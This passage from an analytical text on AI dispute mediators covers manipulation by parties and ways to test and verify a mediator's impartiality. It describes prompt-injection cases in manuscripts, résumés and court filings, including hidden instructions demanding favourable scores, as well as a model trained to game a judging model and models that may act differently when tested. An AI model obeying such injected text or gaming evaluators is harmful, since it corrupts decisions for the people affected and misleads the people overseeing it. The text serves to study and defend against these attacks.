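A party that doesn't control the mediator may still be able to manipulate it. Mediators depend on what the parties tell them, so one side can steer even a mediator that is independent, has no preference about the outcome and treats both parties alike. A swap test won't reveal this weakness, because the same manipulation would have worked for the other side. In practice, the weakness favors whichever party is less scrupulous or knows the software better.

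The seller in the jersey dispute could manipulate the mediator in four ways. She could misstate her priorities, for instance by claiming to care more about the refund than she does. She could shape her text to suit the model's known biases, such as a preference for a certain length or tone. She could submit false evidence, such as a doctored screenshot of the website. Or she could use prompt injection, which means including text that the model treats as an instruction instead of as material to assess. Many negotiators would consider misstating priorities ordinary bargaining, but few would say that about doctoring a screenshot.

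### Misstating priorities

Suppose a mediator asks a buyer and a seller to each divide 100 points between two issues, then gives each issue to whoever assigned it more points. The buyer's true weights are 60 for the first issue and 40 for the second, and the seller's are 55 and 45. If both are honest, the buyer gets the first issue and the seller gets the second. If the seller reports 65 and 35, she gets the first issue and the buyer gets the second.

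| Reports | Buyer's true gain | Seller's true gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| The seller reports 65 and 35 | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Both report 100 and 0, and coin tosses break the ties | 50 on average | 50 on average | 100 on average |

The seller gains 10 points from the lie, and the buyer loses 20. She doesn't need to know the buyer's weights. She does prefer the first issue, and whoever wins it loses the second, so overstating her preference can't hurt her. The buyer can reason the same way. If both put all their points on the first issue, the mediator learns nothing about who cares more. Lying is riskier under more complicated rules, and the jersey seller could end up worse off by exaggerating under Nash's rule.

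Parties can also misstate their walk-away values. In the piano sale, splitting the difference between the true values of $400 and $800 gives a price of $600. If the seller claims that the dealer has offered her $600, the proposal rises to $700. But if the buyer also lies and says he can get a similar piano for $550, no price fits both claims, and they lose a sale that would have left them $400 better off in total. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side's value is private and a sale may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary procedure without outside money can guarantee that every worthwhile sale goes ahead.

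### Why rankings don't make people honest

The mediator could ask for rankings instead of points. This limits exaggeration, because a party can put a deal last but can't claim it is a hundred times worse than the others.

Suppose the buyer prefers a refund, then store credit, then a replacement jersey. The seller prefers store credit, then a refund, then a replacement. The mediator gives two points to each party's first choice and one to the second, and breaks ties at random. If both rank the options honestly, the refund and the store credit get three points each. If the seller pretends that a refund is her last choice, the refund drops to two points and the store credit wins. If the buyer also pretends that store credit is his last choice, all three options get two points, and they may end up with the replacement, which both like least.

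The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that

- picks a single outcome from people's rankings, without using chance
- can produce at least three different outcomes, depending on the rankings
- allows people to rank the outcomes in any order.

Under every such rule, either one person always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting.

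The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two possible results. If Adri's parties voted on a single final proposal, neither could gain by rejecting terms it preferred to no deal. But Adri can make up to 15 proposals, so a party may reject an acceptable one in the hope of getting a better one. Rules that use chance can also fall outside the theorem. For example, a mediator could toss a coin and grant the winner's first choice. Nobody would then have a reason to lie, but the mediator would never look for a compromise.

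The theorem also does not imply that manipulation is easy, since the seller needs a fair idea of how the buyer will rank the options. Members of the Habermas Machine's team acknowledge that their system assumes people are sincere, and warn that some may learn to manipulate it through repeated use. This would give repeat players another advantage.

### Writing for the model

A party's AI adviser might learn to exploit a mediator's biases without being asked. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a model to write answers that a judge model would prefer. The model learned to praise its own answers repeatedly and to invent requirements that they met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real when judging the answers, which biased it in their favour. In the jersey dispute, an adviser might write that refund requests normally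 need the original packaging, then point out that the buyer has thrown it away.

A party with access to the mediator's model can test several equally truthful drafts on it and submit the most successful one, much as a deployer can test several models and keep the one that suits it. Forbidding this would be hard, because honest people also revise their statements until they sound convincing. Reducing the model's biases would do more good than policing how people write.

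### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection works because a language model can mistake text in a party's document for the deployer's instructions. Some of the best evidence that people try it comes from peer review, where researchers sometimes use AI to help assess each other's papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) identified 18 papers, posted online by July 2025, with hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for a favourable report. The true number is probably higher, since authors could remove the instructions before making a paper public.

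Some job applicants also hide instructions in their résumés. A study of 196,682 résumés found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. If disputants did this at the same rate, a service that received two submissions in each of 10,000 disputes would get about 200 submissions with hidden instructions.

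The success rate depends on the model and on what the attacker wants. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 conference papers. A hidden instruction to be positive raised the average score from 6.86 to 7.21 out of ten. This increase was smaller than the existing gap between the model's scores and those of human reviewers, who had given the same papers an average of 5.70. More specific instructions worked better. An instruction to give a perfect score succeeded 30% of the time, although the model had never given a ten without it. An instruction to mention only one weakness succeeded equally often. The older GPT-4o-mini followed the perfect-score instruction in 57% of cases and the one-weakness instruction in 81%.

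The rates were much lower in a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead AI agents through the material the agents were processing. An attempt usually counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful without leaving any sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

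Neither study tested a mediator. Their figures also don't show that models became many times safer within a year, because Zhu and colleagues repeated a few fixed instructions, while the competition set a harder goal and counted all the contestants' failed experiments. But the contestants knew more about their targets than a real attacker usually would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the competition's rates as an upper bound for a single exchange.

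Even a low success rate is worrying if a party can practise on the same model. At 0.5% per attempt, a party making 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then submit only the version that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

### Cases in court

Courts have already faced prompt injection. In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, found that two lawyers had hidden an instruction in a claim, telling the court's AI to treat the claim leniently. The court's system flagged the passage before the model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about $16,000, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. A court in Bahia later sanctioned another lawyer for a similar attempt, the OECD's *Lawyer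 Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports.

In August 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a case about health records. His filings contained hidden instructions for any AI system to agree with him. Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, and the judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy. But he held that the attempt was wrong whether or not it worked, and compared it to contacting a judge without the other side's knowledge. Elliott now has to file on paper, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*.

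Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* reports that Elliott called the hidden text an "audit" of whether the court used AI. Some researchers in the peer review cases gave a similar excuse. Lin replies that a genuine trap wouldn't need to ask for a result that benefits its author, which is also a good answer to Elliott.

The news site 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT, which ruled against it. When asked about the hidden text, ChatGPT said it had noticed and ignored the instructions, but that they cast doubt on the filer's good faith, according to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only one test, the motion may have been weak anyway, and a model's account of what influenced it isn't reliable.

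These cases all come from courts, which publish their decisions. Mediation and most arbitration are private, so similar attempts there could easily go unreported.

### Defences against hidden instructions

A deployer can label the parties' text as material to assess and choose a model trained to ignore instructions inside it. This helps, but Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers have got past defences that were once reported to stop every attack. They also recommend restricting what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. This works well for an email assistant, which ordinary software can stop from sending money, but less well for a mediator, whose proposal should depend on what the parties wrote. The deployer could still have one model fill in a fixed form with each side's requests, dates and amounts, and have software or another model work only from the form. A hidden instruction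 could then corrupt an entry on the form, where the parties might notice it, but it couldn't directly determine the settlement.

Cleaning documents removes much of the hidden text before it reaches the model. Lin suggests comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible on the page. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system that converts grant applications to a standard form and counts suspected injection attempts as part of the evaluation. Automatically penalizing a party for hidden instructions would be risky in a dispute, because the party might not know that someone else had put them in the document. Cleaning doesn't catch instructions written in visible text.

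Showing each party the other's full text makes it much harder to hide anything, provided they see exactly what the model receives. Before the Connecticut case, Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel made a similar point in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, writing that courts depend on the judge and the system having the same record.

Human review works only if the reviewer reads the submissions. Most successful attacks in the competition left no trace in the agent's final answer, so a reviewer who checks only the mediator's draft proposal could miss a similar attack. But reading every document would remove much of the saving that makes AI mediation attractive for small disputes.

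Sanctions can deter people, but a small fine may not be enough. Suppose a successful injection would gain a party 20% of the amount in dispute, and the fine is 10%. The attempt pays on average whenever the chance of success is more than half the chance of detection. Lawyers also risk their careers. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the bar association in the Brazilian state of Rondônia suspended a lawyer while it investigated him for prompt injection. A private mediator can't fine anyone, but if the parties' agreement allows, it can end the mediation and tell the other side why.

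### False claims and the right of reply

These defences do little against lies. Software can look for a hidden instruction because it tells the model what to do, but a false claim is just another statement about the dispute. The sentence "The listing never mentioned Kobe Bryant" is identical whether the seller is honest or lying, so a filter that removed it would also silence honest sellers. A model can check the claim against other evidence, but a careful liar will keep the story consistent.

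Court rules can make lying riskier without making it easier to detect. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines* explains that, since June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Connecticut's Superior Court vouches that they have independently verified any citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced.

The oldest safeguard is the opponent's right of reply, which lawyers call *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). The buyer visited the website, knows what it looked like and has a reason to examine the seller's screenshot closely. The judge in Elliott's case wrote that people should try to influence a decision "openly, on the record, where the other side may hear it and respond".

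The right of reply depends on an opponent who takes part and knows the facts. In the Parauapebas case, the employer never answered the claim, according to the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's bar association, OAB-MT, so nobody on the other side could spot the hidden instruction or challenge the evidence. The right of reply is also little help against misstated priorities, because the buyer can't know how much the seller really cares about her reviews.

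Even when both parties take part in a mediation, private talks with the mediator prevent each from answering the other's claims. If the seller tells the mediator in confidence that the buyer has tricked three other shops, the buyer can't deny it, because he never hears it. The accusation may still affect every later proposal. Human mediators have the same problem, though they may be better than a model at questioning the seller about her story.

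People need private talks with the mediator to disclose their walk-away values or say that they are afraid, so banning these talks would be too drastic. A better rule is for the mediator to keep a party's priorities confidential but ask permission to put any factual claim about the dispute to the other side before relying on it. If the party refuses, the deployer should keep the claim out of the text from which the model drafts its proposals. Claims about threats or violence need an exception, because passing them on could put someone in danger. The mediator can stop the talks because of such a claim without telling the other side why.

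## Testing impartiality by swapping parties, order and labels

A disputant sees one mediation and can't know how the mediator would have treated somebody else in the same position. But anyone with access to the software can run the dispute again with one detail changed. Researchers used versions of this swap test to find many of the biases described so far. It has five steps:

1. Choose disputes like those the mediator will handle. Include close cases, because a small bias rarely changes the result of a one-sided one.
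2. Fix the facts. In the jersey dispute, the price, the website's wording and the bad reviews stay with the roles of buyer and seller.
3. Exchange one feature, such as the parties' names, the group they belong to, their nationality, the order of their statements or which of them is asking.
4. Run the original and the changed version several times each.
5. Compare the verdicts and the sums of money, and also the tone of the messages and the questions each party has to answer.

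If a tester swaps the names and the order together, either swap could explain a change in the refund, and two biases could cancel out. The tester could instead try every combination, but five features with two settings each give 32 versions of a dispute. Running each version ten times for 200 disputes takes 64,000 runs, which is feasible only with software.

The rest of the text has to fit the new details. If Alice's statement says "as a mother" and the tester changes her name to Bob, the model may react to the contradiction rather than to Bob's gender.

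### Separating bias from instability

Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so some results will change after a swap even if the swapped feature has no effect. Suppose a tester asks a mediator whether to recommend a refund in each of 200 disputes, running every dispute once with a buyer's name common in group X and once with a name common in group Y. The recommendation changes in 36 disputes. In 26 of them the mediator recommends a refund only for the group X buyer, and in the other 10 only for the group Y buyer.

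The McNemar test ignores the 164 disputes in which nothing changed and asks whether the changes lean further to one side than chance would explain. If names made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 10 happens in about 1.1% of sets of 36 tosses, so p is about 0.01. A common approximation uses the number of changes in each direction, b and c:

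(b − c)² / (b + c) = (26 − 10)² / 36 ≈ 7.1.

Chance produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Now suppose the tester also runs the original disputes twice without changing anything, and 24 recommendations change. The flip rate is 12% for identical reruns and 18% for swapped names, so it would be misleading to say that names changed 18% of the outcomes. But instability doesn't explain the lean toward group X buyers, because changes between identical runs should split about evenly between gaining and losing a refund. The best estimate is still that group X buyers get refunds 8 percentage points more often (16 of 200), with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 14 points.

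The calculation assumes the disputes are independent. Two hundred disputes written from ten templates contain much less information than 200 written independently. Testing many features also produces false alarms. A tester who tries 20 harmless features and counts any result with p below 0.05 as bias should expect about one false alarm.

Asking a mediator for a refund amount can reveal smaller biases than asking for a yes-or-no verdict. If the difference between the refunds in two versions of a dispute has a standard deviation of $10, testing about 200 disputes gives an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $2.

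### Swapping countries in Poli-Bias

In August 2026, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues applied the swap test to international conflicts in *Poli-Bias*. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With help from researchers in international law, they wrote 61 templates for invented war crimes and other violations. In one, an army drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building in "Eastville" to kill one suspected militant, and 106 civilians die. Russia attacks Ukraine in one version and the roles are reversed in the other, while the place, the numbers and the year, 2028, stay the same.

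The study used 32 pairs of countries. Half were contested, with either recent fighting (such as Russia and Ukraine) or political tension (such as Greece and Turkey). The other half were controls, either real countries without a recent conflict (such as France and Germany) or invented ones (such as Estrygon and Barataria). Each prompt asked a model to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue for the victim. Each model received 800 pairs of prompts, for a total of 5,600 pairs.

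Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged how differently each pair of answers treated the two countries. It gave 0 to 3 points for each of five dimensions, so the maximum was 15:

- **Framing:** loaded or neutral words, such as "civilian casualties" or "collateral damage"
- **Severity:** how serious and how certain the harm sounds
- **Argument:** how many arguments each side gets, and how thorough they are
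- **Legal standards:** which rules the answer applies
- **Attribution:** how directly the answer assigns responsibility.

| Model | Contested pairs | Control pairs | Gap | Scenario rejected for one country only | Full refusal for one country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
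| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% | 18.0% |

The last two columns cover the contested pairs. All seven models treated contested countries less evenly than control countries, and none of the gaps is likely to be due to chance.

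The raw scores are less informative than how far they exceed the scores from a trivial rewording. Abboud and colleagues mostly ran the models at temperature zero, where an identical prompt usually gives the same answer, so they measured instability by changing the opening from "Consider" to "Please consider". On a sample of contested cases, this change produced an average score of 2.54, compared with 3.78 for swapping the countries, so about two-thirds of the raw score appears without any swap. Swapping added 1.24 points in contested cases and 0.57 in control cases.

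Some of the differences would be hard to notice in a single answer. When asked to classify the abduction of about 3,500 children to serve as soldiers, Mistral-Small-3.2 condemned the act whichever side committed it, but raised the possibility of genocide only when Azerbaijan's forces had taken Armenian children. Across the models, the increase from control to contested pairs was largest for framing, followed by attribution and severity.

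### Refusals and the judging model

Part of the unevenness came from models rejecting the scenario for only one country. When the scenario had Yemen bombing Saudi Arabia, Qwen3.5-397B objected that Yemen's forces couldn't drop such a bomb, but it accepted the reverse. The objection may be correct, but it casts doubt only on the accusation against Yemen. Leaving out the pairs in which Qwen3.5-122B rejected a scenario lowers its contested score from 4.96 to 3.27. Telling it to accept the stated facts lowered its score by 1.08 points, which suggests that developers could fix part of the problem without changing how the model treats any country.

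GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest contested score partly because it refused 21% of the contested prompts, usually in both versions of a scenario. A mediator that refused everybody would satisfy swap invariance but be useless.

The judging model, Claude, might itself be biased about these countries, so Abboud and colleagues checked its scores. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave higher scores but led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Hiding the countries' identities from Claude lowered its scores by 0.25 points for contested pairs and 0.05 for invented ones. That difference of 0.20 points is small compared with most of the gaps, but not with Gemma's 0.50.

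Two students also scored 50 pairs without seeing either judge's scores. Half were the pairs on which the two judges disagreed most, and the researchers picked the other half at random. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the students' agreement with each other was 0.75 across all 50 pairs, and Claude's agreement with them was 0.50. On the random half, the students' agreement with each other was 0.81, and Claude's agreement with them was 0.69.

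The judge is less reliable about which country benefits. Among the pairs with a clear direction, it rated the models as favouring Ukraine over Russia 86% of the time and Israel over Iran 89% of the time. But in a smaller sample, the figure for Israel fell from 87% to 64% when the countries' identities were hidden from the judge. Either the judge's own bias had affected the scores, or it couldn't interpret the answers properly without the identities.

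Abboud and colleagues also varied the user's stated country by adding a line such as "I'm a law student from Ukraine." Answers often changed, but they moved away from the user's country nearly as often as towards it, and only Qwen3.5-397B had a significant overall lean towards it. This effect is much weaker than the sycophancy that Christian and Mazor found when the user was a party to the dispute.

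### Changing only the author's name

Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich kept each text fixed and changed its supposed author. The university's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral wrote statements on 24 controversial topics, then made 192,000 assessments of them. When the prompt named no author, the models' assessments agreed over 90% of the time.

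All four models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, agreed with a text much less when the prompt said that a person from China had written it. DeepSeek's agreement fell by up to 75% on geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty. Most of the models also gave slightly lower ratings to texts supposedly written by another AI.

These models are old, and agreeing with a political statement isn't the same as believing a disputant. But a similar bias could affect cross-border trade disputes, where the file usually includes the supplier's nationality. UZH recommends evaluating a text both with and without its source, which a deployer could do in live cases. It also suggests checking the result with a second model, but that would have helped little here because all four models shared the bias.

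### Developers' tests of political even-handedness

Developers run related tests on political questions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally thorough, helpful and well supported. It also records refusals and whether an answer acknowledges opposing views. In November 2025, even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 89%.

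Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came mainly from requests for persuasive arguments and humorous political stories.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a test that is closer to swapping who is asking. The test has five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

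Neither test holds the facts fixed. The evidence for one policy may be stronger, just as one disputant may have the better case, so fair answers to the two sides may not be equally well supported. A high score is good evidence that a model will help both sides, but weaker evidence that it would treat two identical cases alike. Anthropic's test also covers mainly American politics and stops after one answer.

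Both companies used their own models to grade their own models. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and it agreed with Claude's grades for even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes. They also sometimes apply different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. A mediator could similarly fail one party by answering a request politely without acting on it.

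Anthropic also tests for demographic stereotypes by asking questions about a text, such as which of two people, aged 78 and 22, was forgetful. When the text didn't contain the answer, Mythos 5.1 always said so. When it did, the model was right 89.9% of the time, and was very slightly more likely to call the answer unknown if the correct answer fitted a stereotype. A mediator with a stronger version of this tendency would doubt good evidence because the conclusion sounded prejudiced.

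### Limits of the swap test

Some identities are legally relevant. A buyer may have rights against a shop that they wouldn't have against a private seller, so changing the type of seller should sometimes change the refund. Abboud and colleagues faced this problem with Taiwan, Palestine and Kosovo, whose status as states is contested. When they left out the three pairs involving these places, the gaps still ranged from 0.51 to 1.85 points. Testers need to decide which features are relevant before seeing the results, or they can explain away any awkward finding.

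Changing a buyer's name from Emily to Lakisha changes their apparent race, but may also suggest a different age, income or region. Using many names for each group helps, especially if they vary in these other respects. Even invented names may not be neutral. In Poli-Bias, the judge found that the models favoured Aurelia over Ferrum in 76% of the pairs with a clear direction, and Abboud and colleagues suggest that the names' connotations may be part of the reason.

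An average of zero can hide opposite biases in individual cases. Suppose a mediator favours mothers in custody disputes and men in disputes about car repairs. If the two biases are equally strong and the disputes equally common, the McNemar test will not detect them. The tester could still notice that swapping gender changes far more outcomes than identical reruns do, and could then run each version of a single dispute many times to find where the bias occurs. In one scholarship application that Christian and Mazor examined, GPT-4.1 favoured men whatever their race and Qwen2.5-7B favoured women.

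A judging model may share the mediator's bias. Hiding names keeps nationality from affecting the judge's assessment, but dialect and bluntness can still affect it. If both models rate blunt people as unreasonable, the judge may not flag a cold reply to one. Counting questions and comparing sums of money avoids this problem but misses changes in tone, so people from the affected groups should read some of the conversations too.

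A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A bombing in "Eastville" in 2028 is plainly invented, and a mediator could be fair to invented parties but not to real customers. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and testers can check it for signs that the model recognised the test, but the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that we can count on models to keep revealing this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is one of the best models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Testers can make recognition harder by using realistic disputes that the model hasn't seen before.

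Most test disputes are also very short, whereas real mediation can take days. A slight difference in the first question may lead one party to reveal less, which weakens the summary of that party's case and then the proposal based on it. A test that starts from a finished summary and checks only the verdict would miss this.

### What a test of mediation would need

A test suite for mediators has to follow the whole process. The table lists what a tester could compare after a swap.

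| Stage | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Intake | How many questions each party gets, and how many of them express doubt |
| Summary | Which of each party's points are missing or sound weaker |
| Agenda | Which issues come first, and whether early agreements use up a party's bargaining power |
| Private talks | Warnings, estimates of each party's chances, and leaks of confidential information |
| Proposals | How much each party gains over walking away, in the first proposal and the last |
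| Ending | Who accepts, who walks out, and what the mediator wrote just before |

The parties must be able to react to the mediator, so recorded conversations aren't enough. Other models could play the parties, with the same private priorities and walk-away values in every version. But those models may also react to names. If a model playing the seller bargains harder against Lakisha than against Emily, the difference will look like bias in the mediator. To prevent this, the models playing the parties could see only neutral labels, while software inserts the names into the text that the mediator receives. The tester would then repeat a smaller number of disputes with real people, because simulated parties may give in more easily or take less offence.

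Exchanging names, order and nationality isn't enough either, because a mediator that always proposes half the price would pass. The test suite should also include pairs where the result should change, such as the jersey dispute with and without the archived copy of the website. Other changes should make little or no difference, such as a contractor doubling a demand without new evidence, a claimant mentioning overdue rent, or a party asking openly instead of hinting.

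Finally, the tester has to examine the system that disputants will actually use, with its system prompt, document filters and time limits. Klem and Peters's comparison of apps and programming interfaces showed that a good result for one set-up may not apply to another. A result may also stop applying when the deployer changes the prompt or the developer updates the model.

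## What could assure disputants that the mediator is impartial

Good test results help a disputant only if the tested system is the one that handles her case. Suppose Nadia buys a $600 laptop from a large shopping platform and it arrives with a cracked screen. The platform blames her. Its terms send complaints to an AI mediator that it pays for, and the mediator proposes a refund of $150. Nadia might want proof of four things:

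1. The mediator used the model and instructions that the platform says it used.
2. An auditor tested that same model with those same instructions.
3. The tests showed that the system was impartial.
4. The system handled her own case fairly.

Each of these can be true without the next being true. The platform may truthfully report that it ran version 7 when the auditor tested version 5. An auditor may test version 7 and find that it favours sellers, or may check only whether names affect the outcome. A system that treats customers alike on average can still misread Nadia's account because of her dialect, or accept a doctored photograph of an undamaged parcel as genuine.

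### Disclosure, joint choice and audits

The easiest measure is disclosure. The platform can publish the system prompt, name the model and state who pays for the service. If the platform has instructed the mediator to believe the courier's records over the customer's account, a consumer group could spot that in the prompt. Disclosure works for a model of any size, but Nadia has to trust that the published prompt is the real one. Publishing the prompt also helps anyone who wants to write statements that exploit it.

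Letting both sides choose the system protects Nadia only if she knows as much about the options as the platform does. Suppose there are three candidates, whose average refunds for cases like hers vary with a standard deviation of $30, and each side strikes one out. The platform knows their records and strikes the most generous. Nadia, who doesn't know them, strikes one of the other two at random. The remaining system will typically propose about $13 less than the average candidate. Drawing one of the three at random would be fairer to her at no extra cost.

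An independent audit can produce direct evidence of impartiality for models of any size. But Nadia has to trust the auditor, who may want repeat business from the platform, just as some arbitrators do. A biased system can also pass by luck. If the platform submits five equally biased variants, each with a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. Auditors should therefore publish failures as well as passes.

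Even an audit that the mediator passes honestly can miss a small bias. Suppose an auditor swaps one feature in 200 disputes, and the change in the refund has a standard deviation of $30. If the average change is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −$4 to $4. A $4 bias would be trivial for Nadia, but over a million disputes it would add up to $4 million.

Some certificates do not show that a mediator is impartial. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, concerns how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it assesses their risks. A platform could meet the standard and still use a mediator that favours sellers.

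### Fingerprints of a model and its instructions

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. If the platform publishes the fingerprints of its model and prompt before Nadia complains, an auditor can tell if it later substitutes a more innocent prompt, because the fingerprint won't match.

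Cryptographers call this a commitment. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) explains that a commitment should also hide what it commits to. A plain hash doesn't hide contents that are easy to guess. If the mediator published the hash of the lowest refund Nadia would accept, in whole dollars, the platform could hash every number from 0 to 600 and find the match. Adding a long random string before hashing prevents this.

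Committing to a model takes almost no computation, even for the largest models. But the platform could commit to an impartial model and then use a different one for Nadia's case.

### Secure hardware and the grant proposal

Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes a program when it starts there and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer certifies. The person checking the program supplies a fresh random number for the processor to include in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

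The April 2026 paper *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes using attestation for research grants. The funding agency wants to keep its model and scoring guide secret, so that applicants can't write to please them. Applicants want evidence that the agency used the approved versions on the applications they actually sent. The process would work as follows:

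1. The agency's software hashes the original application. It then removes hidden text, records anything that looks like an instruction to the AI, and hashes the cleaned version.
2. The protected area starts up. The processor signs a hash of the software, model, scoring guide and prompt, and an outside verifier compares it with a public list of approved hashes.
3. The model reads the cleaned application and produces scores, reasons, a list of weaknesses and an estimate of its uncertainty.
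4. The protected area signs a timestamped bundle that links the original application, the cleaned version, the approved software and the output.
5. The agency stores the bundle in a log that exposes any later change or deletion. An appeal board can check it. A human panel makes the funding decision.

According to the paper, "remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." A biased model would get a valid signature every time. Applicants also have to trust the chip maker, the outside verifier and whoever keeps the list of approved hashes. The paper recommends an independent keeper, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. The cleaning happens outside the protected area, so applicants depend on the agency's logging for that step.

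Attestation is already feasible for language models. Microsoft offers a service that runs a model in a protected area and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. The grant proposal gives no figures for the overhead, which depends on the workload. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation ties a provider to particular chips and doesn't extend to others, such as TPUs or Trainium.

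An auditor can also run tests inside the protected area. The grant proposal takes this idea from earlier work on AI safety tests. The audit report would then include the hash of the tested system. If the bundle from Nadia's case contains the same hash, she has good evidence that the auditor tested the system she used.

### Two opposed parties and private talks

A grant applicant deals only with the agency, but Nadia's mediator also reads the platform's submissions and talks to each side in private, so neither party can see the whole record. The bundle could instead contain a separate commitment for each private talk. Nadia could then check that the mediator received her messages unaltered, and if either side complained, an independent auditor could open both sides' records.

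The case for secret instructions is also weaker in mediation. The grant proposal acknowledges that applicants might infer the scoring criteria from a large number of funding decisions. A platform with thousands of disputes could infer the mediator's instructions in the same way, but Nadia couldn't, so secrecy would mostly keep them from her. Someone who represents consumers should at least be able to read the instructions.

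A grant evaluation can be a single run, but a mediator may send fifty messages over a week, each depending on earlier ones. The deployer would have to link the records of these messages so that nobody could leave one out. The grant proposal lists such linking, with each stage kept confidential, as unfinished work.

Deployers could also rerun the model and discard proposals they don't like. Suppose the model proposes $150 in one run out of five and more in the rest. A deployer would need five attempts on average to get the $150 proposal, and the attestation for that run would still be genuine. One solution is to log every run. Another is to fix the model's random choices in advance, using a number from each party. Each party would commit to its number before seeing the other's, so neither could steer the result.

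### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. It can show that a committed model produced a particular answer, without anyone having to trust a chip maker. Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

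In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which they tested on a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one high-end graphics card can process about 110 tokens per second. Generating a proof takes roughly 72 times as much graphics-card time as running the model normally, and checking one takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary 24-thread processor.

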